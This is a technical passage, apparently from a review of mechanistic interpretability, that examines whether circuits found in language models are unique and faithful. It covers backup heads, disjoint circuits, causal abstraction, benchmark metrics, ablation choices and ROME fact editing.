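Researchers could settle this by repeating the study by Han and colleagues on one of the same models, but keeping the scores for each example separate. They would compare the highest-scoring neurons for pairs of examples from the same task, from different tasks in one domain, and from different domains. As before, all four domains should use the same formats. If each domain has its own pool of neurons, two examples from one domain should share more of these neurons than two from different domains, even if both overlaps are small.

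The researchers would also need to test whether the pool has a limit, by collecting the top neurons from more and more examples in a domain and checking how many of a new example's neurons are already in the collection. In the invented case, the top neurons from ten problems would include about 89% of the 100 arithmetic neurons, and later problems would add few. Ablating the whole collection should then make most new arithmetic problems fail and leave grammar intact, which would be good evidence for a module. If each new example instead kept adding many new neurons, the domain's neurons would come from many separate computations rather than one module.

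## Is there only one circuit for a task?

Circuits can differ because researchers traced them on different examples or prompts. But there may also be many good circuits for a single set of prompts, which is a more serious problem for the fourth claim, that a division of labour is the network's own. The first signs of this came from experiments in which the model kept working after researchers removed parts that seemed essential.

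### Backup heads and the hydra effect

In GPT-2 small, removing all three name mover heads barely affects performance on the indirect object task, because backup heads take over. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found similar compensation in a Google DeepMind language model with 7 billion weights.

They gave the model prompts that call for a fact, such as the sport that Honus Wagner played, and measured the importance of each layer in two ways. First, they applied the model's output matrix to what the layer adds to the residual stream, which shows how much the layer itself raises the logit of the model's top answer. Second, they ablated the layer by replacing its output with its output on other prompts, and recorded how far the final logit fell.

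For most prompts and layers, ablation gave the smaller figure, although one would expect it to give the larger one because it removes the layer's own contribution and may also disrupt later layers. In one example, ablating the attention heads in layer 18 caused those in layer 20 to contribute more to the logit of the top answer, and later MLP blocks to lower it less. Suppose a layer adds 4 to the logit. If removing it leads a later attention layer to add 1.5 more and the MLP blocks to subtract 1 less, the logit falls by only 1.5.

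The compensation was usually partial. It also occurred in networks trained without dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training and might have explained the redundancy.

### Two circuits with few edges in common

Backup heads do little until other heads fail. Chen and colleagues argue that a model also has many circuits for the same task, all present during normal operation. They dispute what they call the functional anisotropy hypothesis, the assumption that each function has a unique or nearly unique mechanism.

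They first used DiscoGP, which searches for stand-alone circuits, to find a circuit R for the indirect object task in GPT-2 small. They then searched again with an extra penalty:

overlap penalty = (1/|E|) Σ pₑ, summed over the edges e in R

Here |E| is the number of edges in the whole model, and pₑ, which lies between 0 and 1, rises as the search favours keeping edge e. The penalty steers the search away from edges in the first circuit. The rest of the objective still rewards circuits that are small, give the right answers, and reduce the model to chance performance when removed.

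| | Circuit A | Circuit B |
|---|---|---|
| Edges | 1,158 | 1,289 |
| Accuracy of the circuit alone | 100% | 100% |
| Accuracy of the model without the circuit | 46.2% | 45.8% |

The two circuits share 96 of the 2,351 edges that appear in either, an overlap of 4.1%. Two random selections of the same sizes would share about 46 edges, so the overlap is above chance but very small. Without the penalty, circuits from two random seeds overlapped by 18.5%.

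The components in the two circuits overlapped much more, at 64%. But each circuit uses around 70% of the available components, so two random selections of that size would overlap by about 54%. The shared components are therefore weak evidence that the circuits work in the same way.

Chen and colleagues found twenty circuits with the penalty. Of the 7,382 edges that appeared in at least one of these circuits, only 11 appeared in all twenty. Pairs of circuits for grammar tasks and for completing Python documentation overlapped by 5–11%, and every circuit in these pairs was at least 91% accurate. Other search methods also found different circuits when small details changed. ACDC did so when it tested the heads within a layer in a different order, and edge attribution patching did so when only the names in the prompts changed.

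### A circuit with three edges

The 11 shared edges were over 90% accurate on their own. Chen and colleagues searched among them and found a three-edge circuit that was 86.7% accurate. It runs from the input to the first MLP block, then to the values of one attention head in the eleventh layer, then to the output.

A simple shortcut could explain how such a small circuit works. Wang and colleagues classified this head as a negative name mover, which lowers the logit of the name it attends to. No information reaches the head's queries or keys in the three-edge circuit, so it must attend equally to every position. It would then lower the logit of a name that occurs twice by about twice as much as that of a name that occurs once, which is enough to favour "Mary" in a sentence with one "Mary" and two "Johns".

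The full model hardly needs any single one of these edges.

| Edges removed from the full model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Any one of the three | 99.8–99.9% |
| Any two of the three | 31.3–31.6% |
| All three | 31.2% |

The three edges form a chain, so removing any one of them breaks it. The further damage from removing a second edge must therefore come from other paths that use the same edges. The three-edge circuit can do most of the task on its own, but the full model can also do the task without it.

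The searches used two kinds of prompt, which differ in whether the giver's name comes first or second. When Chen and colleagues searched for each kind separately, they found small circuits that worked well without any of the three edges. When they searched for circuits that handled both kinds, the three edges together seemed essential. Removing all of them from the larger circuits cut average accuracy to 52.3%, and a search that could not use them found no circuit above 80%.

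### Why different subsets can give the same answer

Chen and colleagues explain the many circuits by treating the model's output as a sum of contributions from its edges. Suppose six edges add 5, 4, 3, 3, 2 and 1 to the logit difference in favour of "Mary". They can be split into three pairs that each add 6 (5 and 1, 4 and 2, 3 and 3). These three circuits share no edges but produce the same output.

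In a larger network, such coincidences become unavoidable because there are far more possible circuits than possible totals. There are about 17 trillion ways to choose 10 edges from 100. If each edge contributes a whole number from −10 to 10, there are only 201 possible totals, so more than 86 billion circuits must have the same total.

The guarantee weakens as a circuit has to match the model on more prompts. With two prompts, there are 201², or 40,401, possible pairs of totals. With six, there are about 66 trillion combinations, more than the number of circuits, so a match is no longer certain. Requiring a circuit to match the logits of many tokens has the same effect.

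Chen and colleagues turn this argument into a theorem that rests on strong assumptions. The edges' effects must add up almost linearly, and the model's answer must lead the alternatives by a wide enough margin that small errors don't change it. The proof also assumes that the two circuits match the full model, because the counting argument shows only that they match each other. The theorem therefore explains how a model could have many circuits for a task, but it doesn't show that GPT-2 must have them.

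There is some evidence that effects in real models are roughly additive. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) studied questions with a hidden step, such as one that leads from *The Lion King* to its main character, Simba, and then to Scar. Yavuz selected 12 neurons for each question and set them to the activations they would have on the first step alone. Across three models with 1 to 1.7 billion weights, this made the model prefer the intermediate answer ("Simba" in this example) in 28 of 32 cases.

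Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group of 12 neurons. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change the model's preference. The summed effects of individual neurons predicted the effects of subsets fairly well (R² of 0.84 to 0.90), although the actual effects were typically about a fifth smaller than the sums.

Separate subsets worked in 13 of the 15 cases where the model only weakly favoured the right answer, but in only 4 of the 13 where it favoured it more strongly. This is expected if the neurons only have to raise the total above a threshold, though Yavuz chose the cutoff between weak and strong after seeing some of the results. Activations from unrelated questions also weakened the right answer considerably, so part of the effect is general disruption.

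### How much the task demands

The indirect object test is easy for a circuit to pass. It counts an answer as correct if the right name gets a higher probability than the other name in the sentence. Guessing would score 50%, and a circuit could score 100% even if it would never produce a name. Many different circuits might therefore pass it.

Chen and colleagues ran Edge Pruning several times on the task, first optimising circuits only to produce the right name and then to match the model's probabilities for every token.

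| What the circuit had to match | Lowest overlap between two runs | Average edges | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The choice of name | 0.064 | 320 | 98.7% |
| The full output distribution | 0.34 | 499 | 97.0% |

Two equal-sized circuits with an overlap of 0.34 share about half their edges, compared with about 12% at an overlap of 0.064. Overlap rose similarly on the Python task, from 0.109 to 0.344. The larger circuits would overlap more by chance, but only by about three percentage points on the Python task and less than one on the name task.

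Chen and colleagues argue that the stricter requirement makes the circuits look more stable than they are, because it retains edges that preserve the rest of the output and have nothing to do with choosing the name. That may be true, but the comparison also supports the conclusion that some of the variety came from requiring the circuits to reproduce very little of the model's behaviour. The circuits varied less under the stricter requirement, though half of the edges could still differ.

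### Working alone and working inside the model

Removing circuit A from GPT-2 small leaves 1,193 of circuit B's 1,289 edges in place, along with about 30,000 others, but the model's accuracy falls to 46.2%, slightly worse than guessing. If B were an independent mechanism for the task, the model should still do well.

The search partly explains this result, because it rewarded circuits whose removal made the model fail. Some of the 96 shared edges may also be crucial. The shared edges probably include the three edges of the small circuit, which came from comparing many circuits found this way. Removing just those three from the full model cuts its accuracy to about 31%.

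Another possibility is that B works only when its components receive zeros from every edge outside it, as they do when researchers test B alone. Inside the model, they also receive signals from thousands of other edges, some of which may make the wrong name more likely. An accuracy of 31%, well below chance, suggests that some parts of the model do raise the likelihood of the wrong name once others are missing.

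The experiments therefore show that researchers can extract many different circuits that each do the task alone. They don't show that the model contains many independent mechanisms, each of which could take over if the others failed. Backup heads are better evidence for that kind of redundancy, because the model keeps working when the name movers are removed. A more direct test of circuits A and B would remove the 1,062 edges that are in A but not B and, separately, the edges that are in B but not A. If the model still did the task in both cases, that would be much stronger evidence that the two circuits are real alternatives.

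### Different edges, same mechanism

Two circuits with different edges may also be versions of the same mechanism. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, studied a copying task in which a model sees five unrelated words, a target word, ten more words, and then the first five again, and has to produce the target. This is harder than choosing between two names because any word in the model's vocabulary could be the answer.

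Researchers used ACDC to trace 75 circuits in five Pythia models, which have 70 million to 1.4 billion weights. They traced the circuits on five groups of words (common, rare, two in between, and a mixture), with three samples from each group. In the largest model, even circuits traced on different samples from the same group had an average overlap of only 0.39. Circuits from different groups had an overlap of 0.37, so word frequency made little further difference.

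Most of the differences had little effect on what the circuits did. In every model with more than 70 million weights, the edges shared by most word groups recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Edges found for only one group helped the other groups 81–97% as much as they helped their own. In small models trained to follow two different rules, using separate components for each, the tests correctly detected the difference.

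Makou and colleagues found a common core where Chen and colleagues found almost none. But Chen and colleagues deliberately pushed their circuits apart, while Makou and colleagues repeated an ordinary search. A copying task may also have an unusually clear mechanism. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied researchers' analysis choices instead of the words and reported that the resulting circuits were not functionally interchangeable.

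### Many explanations of a tiny network

In a very small network, researchers can check every possible circuit. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* does this to test identifiability, which here means that only one explanation meets the accepted standards. The first network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. A network could do this by computing "x or y, but not both", or by checking separately for "x without y" and "y without x".

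Of all the possible circuits in this network, 85 gave perfect answers on their own. The researchers then tried to interpret the neurons in each circuit as logic gates, such as AND and OR. They found an average of 536 interpretations per circuit that were consistent with the neurons' activations, or more than 45,000 explanations in total. When they started with two candidate algorithms and looked for places where the network might implement them, they found 159 places that passed every test.

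The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 as each hidden layer grew from two to five neurons. Networks trained on several logic tasks at once had fewer interpretations, so training on many tasks might make large models less ambiguous, but the decline levelled off after about four tasks. A larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones still had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers.

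Choosing the smallest circuit does not guarantee a unique answer, because several circuits can tie for smallest. Méloux and colleagues give a simple example in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*. Two units, A and B, each copy the input, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1. A circuit containing only A and a circuit containing only B both give the right output for every input, and no smaller circuit does.

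Further interventions can distinguish between these circuits. When the input is 0, setting A to 1 changes the network's output to 1, but the circuit containing only B predicts no change. Setting B to 1 rules out the circuit containing only A in the same way. Only the circuit containing both units predicts every result. It describes this network better than the smaller circuits do because it includes the redundancy.

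### Causal abstraction

Causal abstraction applies this idea to whole algorithms. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if the network's activations can be mapped to the algorithm's variables so that interventions on the two have matching effects. An algorithm can give the same answers as the network without meeting this condition.

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) uses the indirect object task as an example. Its algorithm has one internal variable, which records whether the second clause begins with the first or the second name. The algorithm then outputs the other name. For "Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", the variable is "second" and the answer is "Juana". Changing the variable to "first" should change the answer to "Kristi".

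To test whether a network uses this variable, researchers choose an invertible function φ, called an alignment map, and apply it to the activations h at one layer. They take one part of φ(h) to represent the variable, replace it with the same part from a run on another sentence, and convert the result back:

h′ = φ⁻¹(φ(h) with one part replaced)

The network then continues from h′. Interchange intervention accuracy is the proportion of such swaps after which the network gives the answer that the algorithm predicts. Researchers usually train φ to maximise it.

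Sutter and colleagues proved that this test becomes almost meaningless if φ can be any invertible function. Under five assumptions, every algorithm that solves a task is a causal abstraction of every network that solves it. The most important assumptions are that different inputs always produce different activations and that every layer has, for each possible output, some activation that produces it. A sufficiently complex map can then perform the computation that researchers attribute to the network, by identifying the input from its activation, computing what the algorithm would output after the swap, and selecting an activation that makes the network give that output.

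This also happened in practice, even in networks that could not do the task. With complex maps, the indirect object algorithm fitted Pythia models perfectly when their weights were still random. A model with 410 million weights began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but one such map had nearly perfect accuracy throughout training. Linear maps came close to perfect accuracy only once the model was fully trained.

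One proposed restriction is therefore to allow only linear maps. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) points out that the triviality result depends on unconstrained maps. But allowing only linear maps assumes that the network represents the relevant variables linearly, which may be false. Sutter and colleagues also found that linear maps sometimes scored higher than the network's own accuracy, so even these maps may learn part of the task.

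Linear maps can also make parts of a network that have no effect on the output appear to have one. *Parasite Features* (2026) describes a map that combines an inert neuron, which has no effect on the output, and a causal direction, which does, into a single diagonal direction. Suppose two inputs differ by 2 in the inert neuron and not at all in the causal direction. Swapping their values along the diagonal changes their values along the causal direction by 1, so the inert neuron appears to affect the output.

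Another safeguard is to test a map on new kinds of input. Sutter and colleagues trained a complex map on one set of names, and its accuracy was low when they tested it on different names. The map had fitted the training names instead of finding a general variable for their order. Such a test can rule out maps that memorise their training inputs, but several maps may still generalise equally well.

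## Do the tests of a circuit pick out the right one?

When several circuits could explain the same behaviour, researchers usually prefer the most faithful one. This works only if the most faithful circuit is also the right one, and nobody knows the right circuit in a large language model. Researchers have therefore tried their methods on systems whose workings they already know, and on untrained networks, which have no learned organisation to find. They have also checked whether faithfulness depends on experimental details unrelated to the circuit.

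### Taking apart a microprocessor

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied standard neuroscience methods to a simulation of the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and the Commodore 64. Engineers understand this chip completely, from its 3,510 transistors up to the units that fetch instructions and do arithmetic. Jonas and Kording treated three video games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, as the behaviours to explain.

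"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" describes an experiment in which researchers removed one transistor at a time from a simulated chip and checked whether each of three video games would still start. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Each of the other 385 stopped some games but not others. A researcher who didn't know the chip might call some of these "Donkey Kong transistors".

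The transistors carry out simple operations, such as adding binary digits, so it would be a mistake to conclude that any of them is specific to one game. Yet a transistor whose removal stops only *Donkey Kong* and another whose removal stops only *Space Invaders* form a double dissociation, the usual test for separate modules. The test is misleading here because each game combines many operations. Jonas and Kording suggest that removing transistors would have been more informative if the chip had been repeating a single operation. Most language tasks also combine several operations, so they pose the same problem.

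Recording activity was also misleading, because some transistors closely tracked the brightness of the last pixel drawn but had no direct role in setting it. A search for the main patterns of activity did pick up the chip's clock and its signal for reading and writing memory. The methods therefore found real features of the chip, but they didn't produce anything like an engineer's account of how it works. The experiment shows that this kind of inference can mislead, but it isn't evidence about how language models are organised, since a chip is not a trained network and the experiment removed only single transistors.

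### Networks built to run a known algorithm

Tracr, a compiler by Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023), turns a short program into the weights of a tiny transformer, so researchers can work out the right circuit from the program. But Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) showed in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* that even such a network can have two right circuits.

One Tracr model reads a string and gives, at each position, the share of characters so far that are "x". For "xaxx", the answers are 1, 1/2, 2/3 and 3/4. The model has an edge from the input to an attention head, and of the information this edge carries, the model uses only position. Positions are the same in every string, so replacing the edge's activation with one from another string changes nothing, and the edge seems unnecessary. But replacing the activation with zeros removes the information about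 position, and the edge then seems essential.

This explains why ACDC seemed to fail on these models when Conmy and colleagues tested it. They searched by replacing activations with those from other inputs, but compared the results with the circuit the model needs when activations are replaced with zeros. When Miller and colleagues used the same kind of replacement for the search and the reference circuit, ACDC and two other methods recovered the circuits perfectly.

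Compiled networks may be unusually tidy, so Gupta and colleagues (2024) built InterpBench, a collection of networks trained, rather than compiled, to implement a specified circuit. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) trained a similar network on the indirect object task for *MIB*, their Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark. They score methods on it by AUROC, the probability that a method ranks a random edge from the known circuit above a random edge from outside it. Perfect ranking gives 1, and guessing gives about 0.5.

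### The MIB benchmark

The rest of MIB's circuit track uses ordinary language models, whose circuits nobody knows. It covers four kinds of task (indirect objects, arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about colours, and school science questions) and four models with up to 8 billion weights. Methods have to supply circuits of different sizes, and two measures summarise their faithfulness:

CPR = ∫ f(k) dk

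CMD = ∫ |1 − f(k)| dk

Here f(k) is the faithfulness of the circuit that contains a fraction k of the model's edges, and both integrals run from 0 to 1. If circuits of every size matched the model exactly, CPR would be 1 and CMD would be 0. If they all favoured the right answer three times as strongly as the model does, CPR would improve to 3 but CMD would worsen to 2.

Mueller and colleagues' results show that finding a known circuit and matching a model's behaviour can be quite different achievements.

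| Method | Finding the known circuit (AUROC, higher is better) | Matching GPT-2 small on indirect objects (CMD, lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG, blending activations | 0.81 | 0.03 |
| EAP, using average activations | 0.78 | 0.29 |
| EAP, using the paired prompt's activations | 0.73 | 0.03 |
| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 |
| Exact patching of each edge | 0.28 | 0.02 |

Exact patching gave the circuits that matched GPT-2 most closely, but did worse than random scores at finding the circuit in the only network where it was known. These results come from different networks, so the contrast may not hold generally. Mueller and colleagues also used fewer examples for exact patching because it is slow.

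Another weakness of patching parts one at a time is that other parts may compensate. In *Slaying the Hydra*, Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026) measured this in the indirect object circuit. Ordinary patching gave the backup name movers an effect of 0.74 and the name movers only 0.14. The researchers also averaged over experiments that held various later components at their original values to stop them from compensating. This gave the name movers an effect of 1.16 and the backups 0.60.

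Scores on MIB have risen quickly. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition in which one team averaged the edge scores from four methods. This raised CPR for GPT-2 on the indirect object task to 2.43, compared with 1.85 for a standard version of EAP-IG. Another team discarded edges whose scores changed sign when it resampled the data. Its circuits had some of the lowest CMDs on the indirect object task, but for Llama on multiple-choice questions its CMD was 0.45, compared with 0.09 for plain EAP.

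MAttr now leads the benchmark with an average CPR of 5.6, against 1.95 for the runner-up. Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka attribution*, train it to rank a model's parts so that circuits of any size favour the right answer as strongly as possible. A CPR of 5.6 means that, averaged over sizes, its circuits favour the right answer more than five times as strongly as the full model does. The researchers point out two flaws in the measure. Faithfulness has no upper limit, so very high values at some sizes can hide failures at others. Large circuits also dominate the total, and even a random ranking scores about 0.25 because faithfulness has to rise from 0 to 1 as the circuit grows from half the model to all of it.

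The result is the opposite on CMD. Vaidyanathan and colleagues compared MAttr's circuits with those from their own method, which scores components in groups. They added up 1 − CMD over MIB's twelve combinations of model and task, so a perfect total would be 12. Their method scored 9.1 and MAttr scored 1.0. The random circuits in MIB's original results would total about 3.3, although those circuits were made of edges rather than whole components. On this rough comparison, the circuits from MAttr, the leading method, are further from the model's behaviour than random circuits, because they overshoot it so far.

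Mueller and colleagues intended CPR to find the parts of a model that promote a behaviour, and CMD to explain everything the model does to produce it. CMD is therefore the better guide to a model's organisation, but neither measure shows whether a circuit is specific to its task. Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested specificity by removing a circuit and subtracting the average damage to other tasks from the damage to its own. In Qwen3 1.7B, removing the heads that one version of EAP-IG ranked highest disrupted four of five tasks about as much as removing those chosen by the best methods. But for three of the five tasks, removing the circuit did more damage, on average, to other tasks than to the circuit's own.

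MIB's other track tests whether methods can find a variable from a proposed algorithm. If a model carries the one when it adds 17 and 25, replacing the carry with its value from 30 + 47, where there is nothing to carry, should change the answer from 42 to 32. In Llama 3.1 8B, the best method achieved this kind of change 65% of the time at the best layer. Features from a sparse autoencoder reached 55%, slightly below the 58% for individual entries of the model's activation vectors. Nobody knows whether Llama uses a carry, so these scores can't show whether the methods missed the variable or there was none to find.

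### Networks with nothing to find

A network with random weights has learned no concepts or division of labour. If a method gives as good results on such a network as on a trained one, those results can't be evidence of what training produced. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) reports this for a common way of judging the features that sparse autoencoders learn, in which one language model describes a feature and another tests the description.

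One likely reason is that even random weights turn different words into different vectors. A feature that responds to "cat" in an untrained network can be real and easy to describe, but it reflects the input rather than anything the network has learned. Likewise, if a probe identified parts of speech with 90% accuracy in an untrained network and 95% in a trained one, only the extra five points would be evidence of training. Hewitt and Liang's control task instead checks how much a probe can memorise by itself.

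*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* and the alignment maps fitted to untrained Pythia models show that the problem extends beyond autoencoders and probes.

Circuit methods can fail in a similar way because faithfulness is a ratio. Suppose an untrained model's logit difference happens to change by 0.02 between two sets of prompts. A circuit that reproduces a change of 0.017 has a faithfulness of 85%, the level at which researchers accepted a circuit in several of the studies above, even though the model can't do the task. The ratio means little unless researchers also report the size of the full model's effect.

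Statistical tests can show more precisely how a circuit compares with chance. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, a 2024 paper by Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, proposes tests of whether a circuit preserves the model's behaviour, whether the behaviour is localised in it, and whether it contains unnecessary parts. The simplest test of this kind compares a circuit with random ones of the same size. If the circuit is more faithful than 990 out of 1,000 random ones, luck is a poor explanation for its score. But many circuits might pass such a test, so it can rule out a bad circuit without identifying the right one.

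### How the ablation changes the score

To calculate faithfulness, researchers must choose what to substitute for the activations outside the circuit, whether to replace whole components or single edges, and which token positions to change. Miller and colleagues compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had made all the same choices. They varied these choices for the indirect object circuit, which had a faithfulness of 87% in the original study.

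Replacing edges instead of whole components raised the score substantially. Replacing edges only at the positions that the circuit specifies, which most closely matches the original hypothesis, gave a median well over 100%. Replacing activations at every position lowered the score, and some combinations of choices put it below 0%. Using activations from single prompts gave lower scores than using averages, and averaging over more prompts gave higher faithfulness.

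A circuit's score also depends on the averaging method. Suppose the full model's logit difference is 4 on one prompt and 0.5 on another, and the circuit's is 3 and 1. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 2/2.25, or 89%. Calculating a percentage for each prompt and then averaging gives (75% + 200%)/2, or 137.5%. The original study used the first method, and Miller and colleagues got much higher figures with the second. They also found that scores differed widely between prompts, so the circuit matched the model on average but not on many individual examples.

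*CircuitKIT* (2026), which presents a toolkit for tracing circuits, warns that changing the ablation can reverse the ranking of discovery methods. Each research group's software tends to fix its own choice of ablation, so faithfulness figures from different papers are often not comparable.

Miller and colleagues conclude that the choice of ablation partly defines the task. If so, the dispute over whether to replace activations with zeros or averages on the indirect object task is partly about which question to ask, and different questions can have different circuits as answers.

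Causal scrubbing, which Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues introduced in 2022, is a stricter test. Researchers hypothesise which information each part of the model uses, then replace the part's activation with one from any input that agrees on that information. If the hypothesis is right, the model should perform about as well as before. The test treats every path from input to output separately, so a part can receive different replacements along different paths. A transformer with 12 layers of 12 heads has about 10¹⁷ such paths, even without distinguishing token positions, so the full test is usually impractical.

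### When faithfulness prefers the worse circuit

If the ablation affects the score, it may also affect which of two circuits scores higher. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* with pairs of circuits of equal size. They used ten InterpBench networks and four tasks in pretrained language models: the indirect object task, choosing a later year (Greater-Than), completing Python documentation, and forming acronyms.

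They gave each circuit two scores. Its faithfulness, F, was the negative of the average KL divergence between its output and the full model's on 100 prompts. Its behavioural score, Q, was the share of answers on which it agreed with the full model on 100 other prompts. For Greater-Than, Q was instead the share of valid answers. When measuring Q, they always replaced the activations outside the circuit with activations from other prompts, which they call resampling. When measuring F, they used resampling, averages or zeros. They counted a pair as misranked if

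Q(B) > Q(W) but F(W) > F(B),

so that faithfulness preferred W, the circuit that behaved less like the model.

They first made circuits without any search, by swapping some parts of a known or published circuit for parts outside it. With resampling, faithfulness misranked 4.4% to 7.8% of pairs of edited circuits on the four language-model tasks. With zeros, the rate on Greater-Than rose from 4.4% to 53.4%, and the circuit wrongly ranked higher had a Q about 26 points lower, on average, than the other circuit in the pair. But when they compared the published indirect object circuit with edited versions, faithfulness misranked only 3.9% of pairs with zeros, compared with 33.9% with averages.

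They then ran four discovery methods 30 times on each task. The table gives the results for pairs of discovered circuits on the four language-model tasks. The loss is how much lower Q was, on average, in pairs where the more faithful circuit had the lower Q. The Edge-SP method learns a mask over edges.

| Discovery method | Misranked, resampling | Average loss | Misranked, zeros | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
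| EAP | 15.9% | 1.8 points | 44.1% | 4.1 points |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% | 1.1 points | 37.6% | 1.4 points |
| ACDC | 20.6% | 0.9 points | 39.9% | 1.4 points |
| Edge-SP | 13.2% | 2.0 points | 42.9% | 11.8 points |

The losses under resampling are small. A one-point difference in Q is one prompt in a hundred, so many of these pairs were nearly tied, and a different set of test prompts might have reversed some of them. The results suggest that choosing by faithfulness is unreliable when circuits are similar, but usually avoids a much worse circuit if both scores use the same kind of replacement.

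Some disagreement is also inevitable because F and Q measure different things. If the full model gives two answers probabilities of 51% and 49%, a circuit that gives them 49% and 51% has a tiny divergence but the wrong answer, while one that gives them 99% and 1% has the right answer but a large divergence. To check how much this mattered, Geng and colleagues repeated the comparison using logit differences and probability differences. The overall rates were 16.4% and 17.6%, close to the 18.0% for the divergence. Across all three kinds of replacement, all three scores ranked the worse circuit above the better one in 1,354 of 15,948 comparisons, and in 144 of these the loss was at least five points.

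Geng and colleagues attribute the misrankings to what they call context distortion. The parts inside a circuit normally receive signals from the rest of the model, and replacing those signals changes how the parts behave. One circuit may rank above another only because the replacements disrupt it less.

To test this, they selected 100 misranked pairs that differed in Q by at least half a point and that faithfulness also misranked on the test prompts. They then restored some of the model's original signals outside the circuits, leaving the circuits unchanged. In 96 cases, they found a restoration that gave the better circuit the higher faithfulness score on both sets of prompts. In 60 cases, restoring about 5% of the groups of connections was enough, where a group is all the replaced connections into one component.

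This is good evidence that the surrounding signals can determine which circuit scores higher, but weaker evidence that restoring them corrects the score. The researchers tried up to 50 restorations for each pair, and they acknowledge that a restored signal may supply information that the circuit could not compute itself. Running the same search on correctly ranked pairs would show how easily a restoration can reverse a ranking, even a correct one.

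Q also comes from an ablation, and resampling may distort a circuit's behaviour just as averages and zeros do, so the "better" circuit is better only under resampling. The 53.4% figure for Greater-Than therefore shows that zeros and resampling rank about half the pairs differently, but not that resampling ranks them correctly. If the two replacements require a circuit to perform different tasks, as Miller and colleagues argue, their rankings should sometimes differ.

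A high Q also does not show that a circuit is the model's actual mechanism, as Geng and colleagues recognise. In their InterpBench results, the circuits that EAP-IG found had a higher average Q than the known circuit of the same size on nine of the ten networks, and both scored 100% on the tenth. The margins were at most about 2.5 points, but choosing the circuit with the highest Q would often have meant rejecting the one that the network was built to contain. The study therefore shows that faithfulness can disagree with another reasonable measure of behaviour, but not how often faithfulness tests reject the true mechanism, or whether any score based on behaviour could reliably identify it.

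### What a careful study should report

These results suggest a set of checks for any claim that a circuit carries out a task:

- **The ablation in full.** This includes the replacement values, the kind of part replaced, the token positions and the method of averaging. The study should repeat the main result with at least one other reasonable ablation and explain what each version asks the circuit to do.
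- **The size of the effect.** A ratio needs the full model's logit difference beside it, along with the spread of scores across individual prompts.
- **Faithfulness at several circuit sizes.** Overshooting the model should count as an error.
- **The effect of removal.** Researchers should remove the circuit from the intact model and measure the damage to its own task and to others. A claim about modules depends on this comparison, and the other tasks should include some that share the format and some that share only one operation.
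- **Baselines that ought to fail.** Random circuits of the same size show how demanding the test is, and the same model with random weights shows how much of the result depends on training.
- **A network with a known circuit.** The method should recover it under the same ablation that defines the right answer.
- **New prompts.** These should include wordings that played no part in the search, and cases where the full model makes mistakes, which a circuit that explains the model should reproduce.
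- **Rival circuits.** The study should repeat the search with other seeds and samples, and report any circuits of similar size that score about as well.

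## Does locating a function make it possible to change it?

Researchers can also test a localisation by editing the part of the network it identifies. If that part carries out the function, they should be able to change the function in a way they chose beforehand while leaving the network's other abilities intact. This is harder than impairing the function, because many kinds of damage will make a model worse at a task, but few changes will make it give one particular new answer. Even so, a successful edit is evidence for a location only if the same edit works less well elsewhere in the network.

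### Editing facts

The best-known attempt is by Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. They looked for the place where a model stores a fact, using a form of activation patching that they call causal tracing. Given "The Space Needle is in downtown", the model should answer "Seattle". The researchers add random noise to the starting vectors of "The Space Needle", so the model loses much of its information about the subject. They then run the noisy prompt again, restore one activation to its original value, and calculate

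indirect effect = P(Seattle, with noise and one activation restored) − P(Seattle, with noise).

Meng and colleagues did this for 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion weights. The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the residual stream only at the last token of the subject's name at layer 15 recovered 8.7 of those points. Restoring MLP outputs at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs recovered only 1.6. They proposed that MLP blocks in the middle layers respond to the subject's name by adding facts about the subject to the stream, and that attention heads in later layers copy the relevant fact to the end of the prompt.

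To test this, they developed Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), which rewrites a fact by changing one weight matrix W in one MLP block. This matrix turns the neurons' activations into the vector that the block adds to the stream. ROME treats it as a memory, in which the activations at the subject's last token are a key k and the output Wk is the value stored under that key. To move the Space Needle to Paris, ROME averages the key over several short texts that end in "Space Needle", giving k\*. It then searches for a value v\* that makes the model answer "Paris" but hardly changes how it completes "Space Needle is a". The new matrix is

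Ŵ = W + (v\* − Wk\*)(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ / (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*)

where C describes how keys usually vary, estimated from Wikipedia text. Multiplying Ŵ by k\* gives exactly v\*. For any other key k, the output shifts in the same direction, but by a fraction (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k) / (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*) of the distance. If this fraction is 0.05 for the Golden Gate Bridge, that bridge's output moves a twentieth as far as the Space Needle's.

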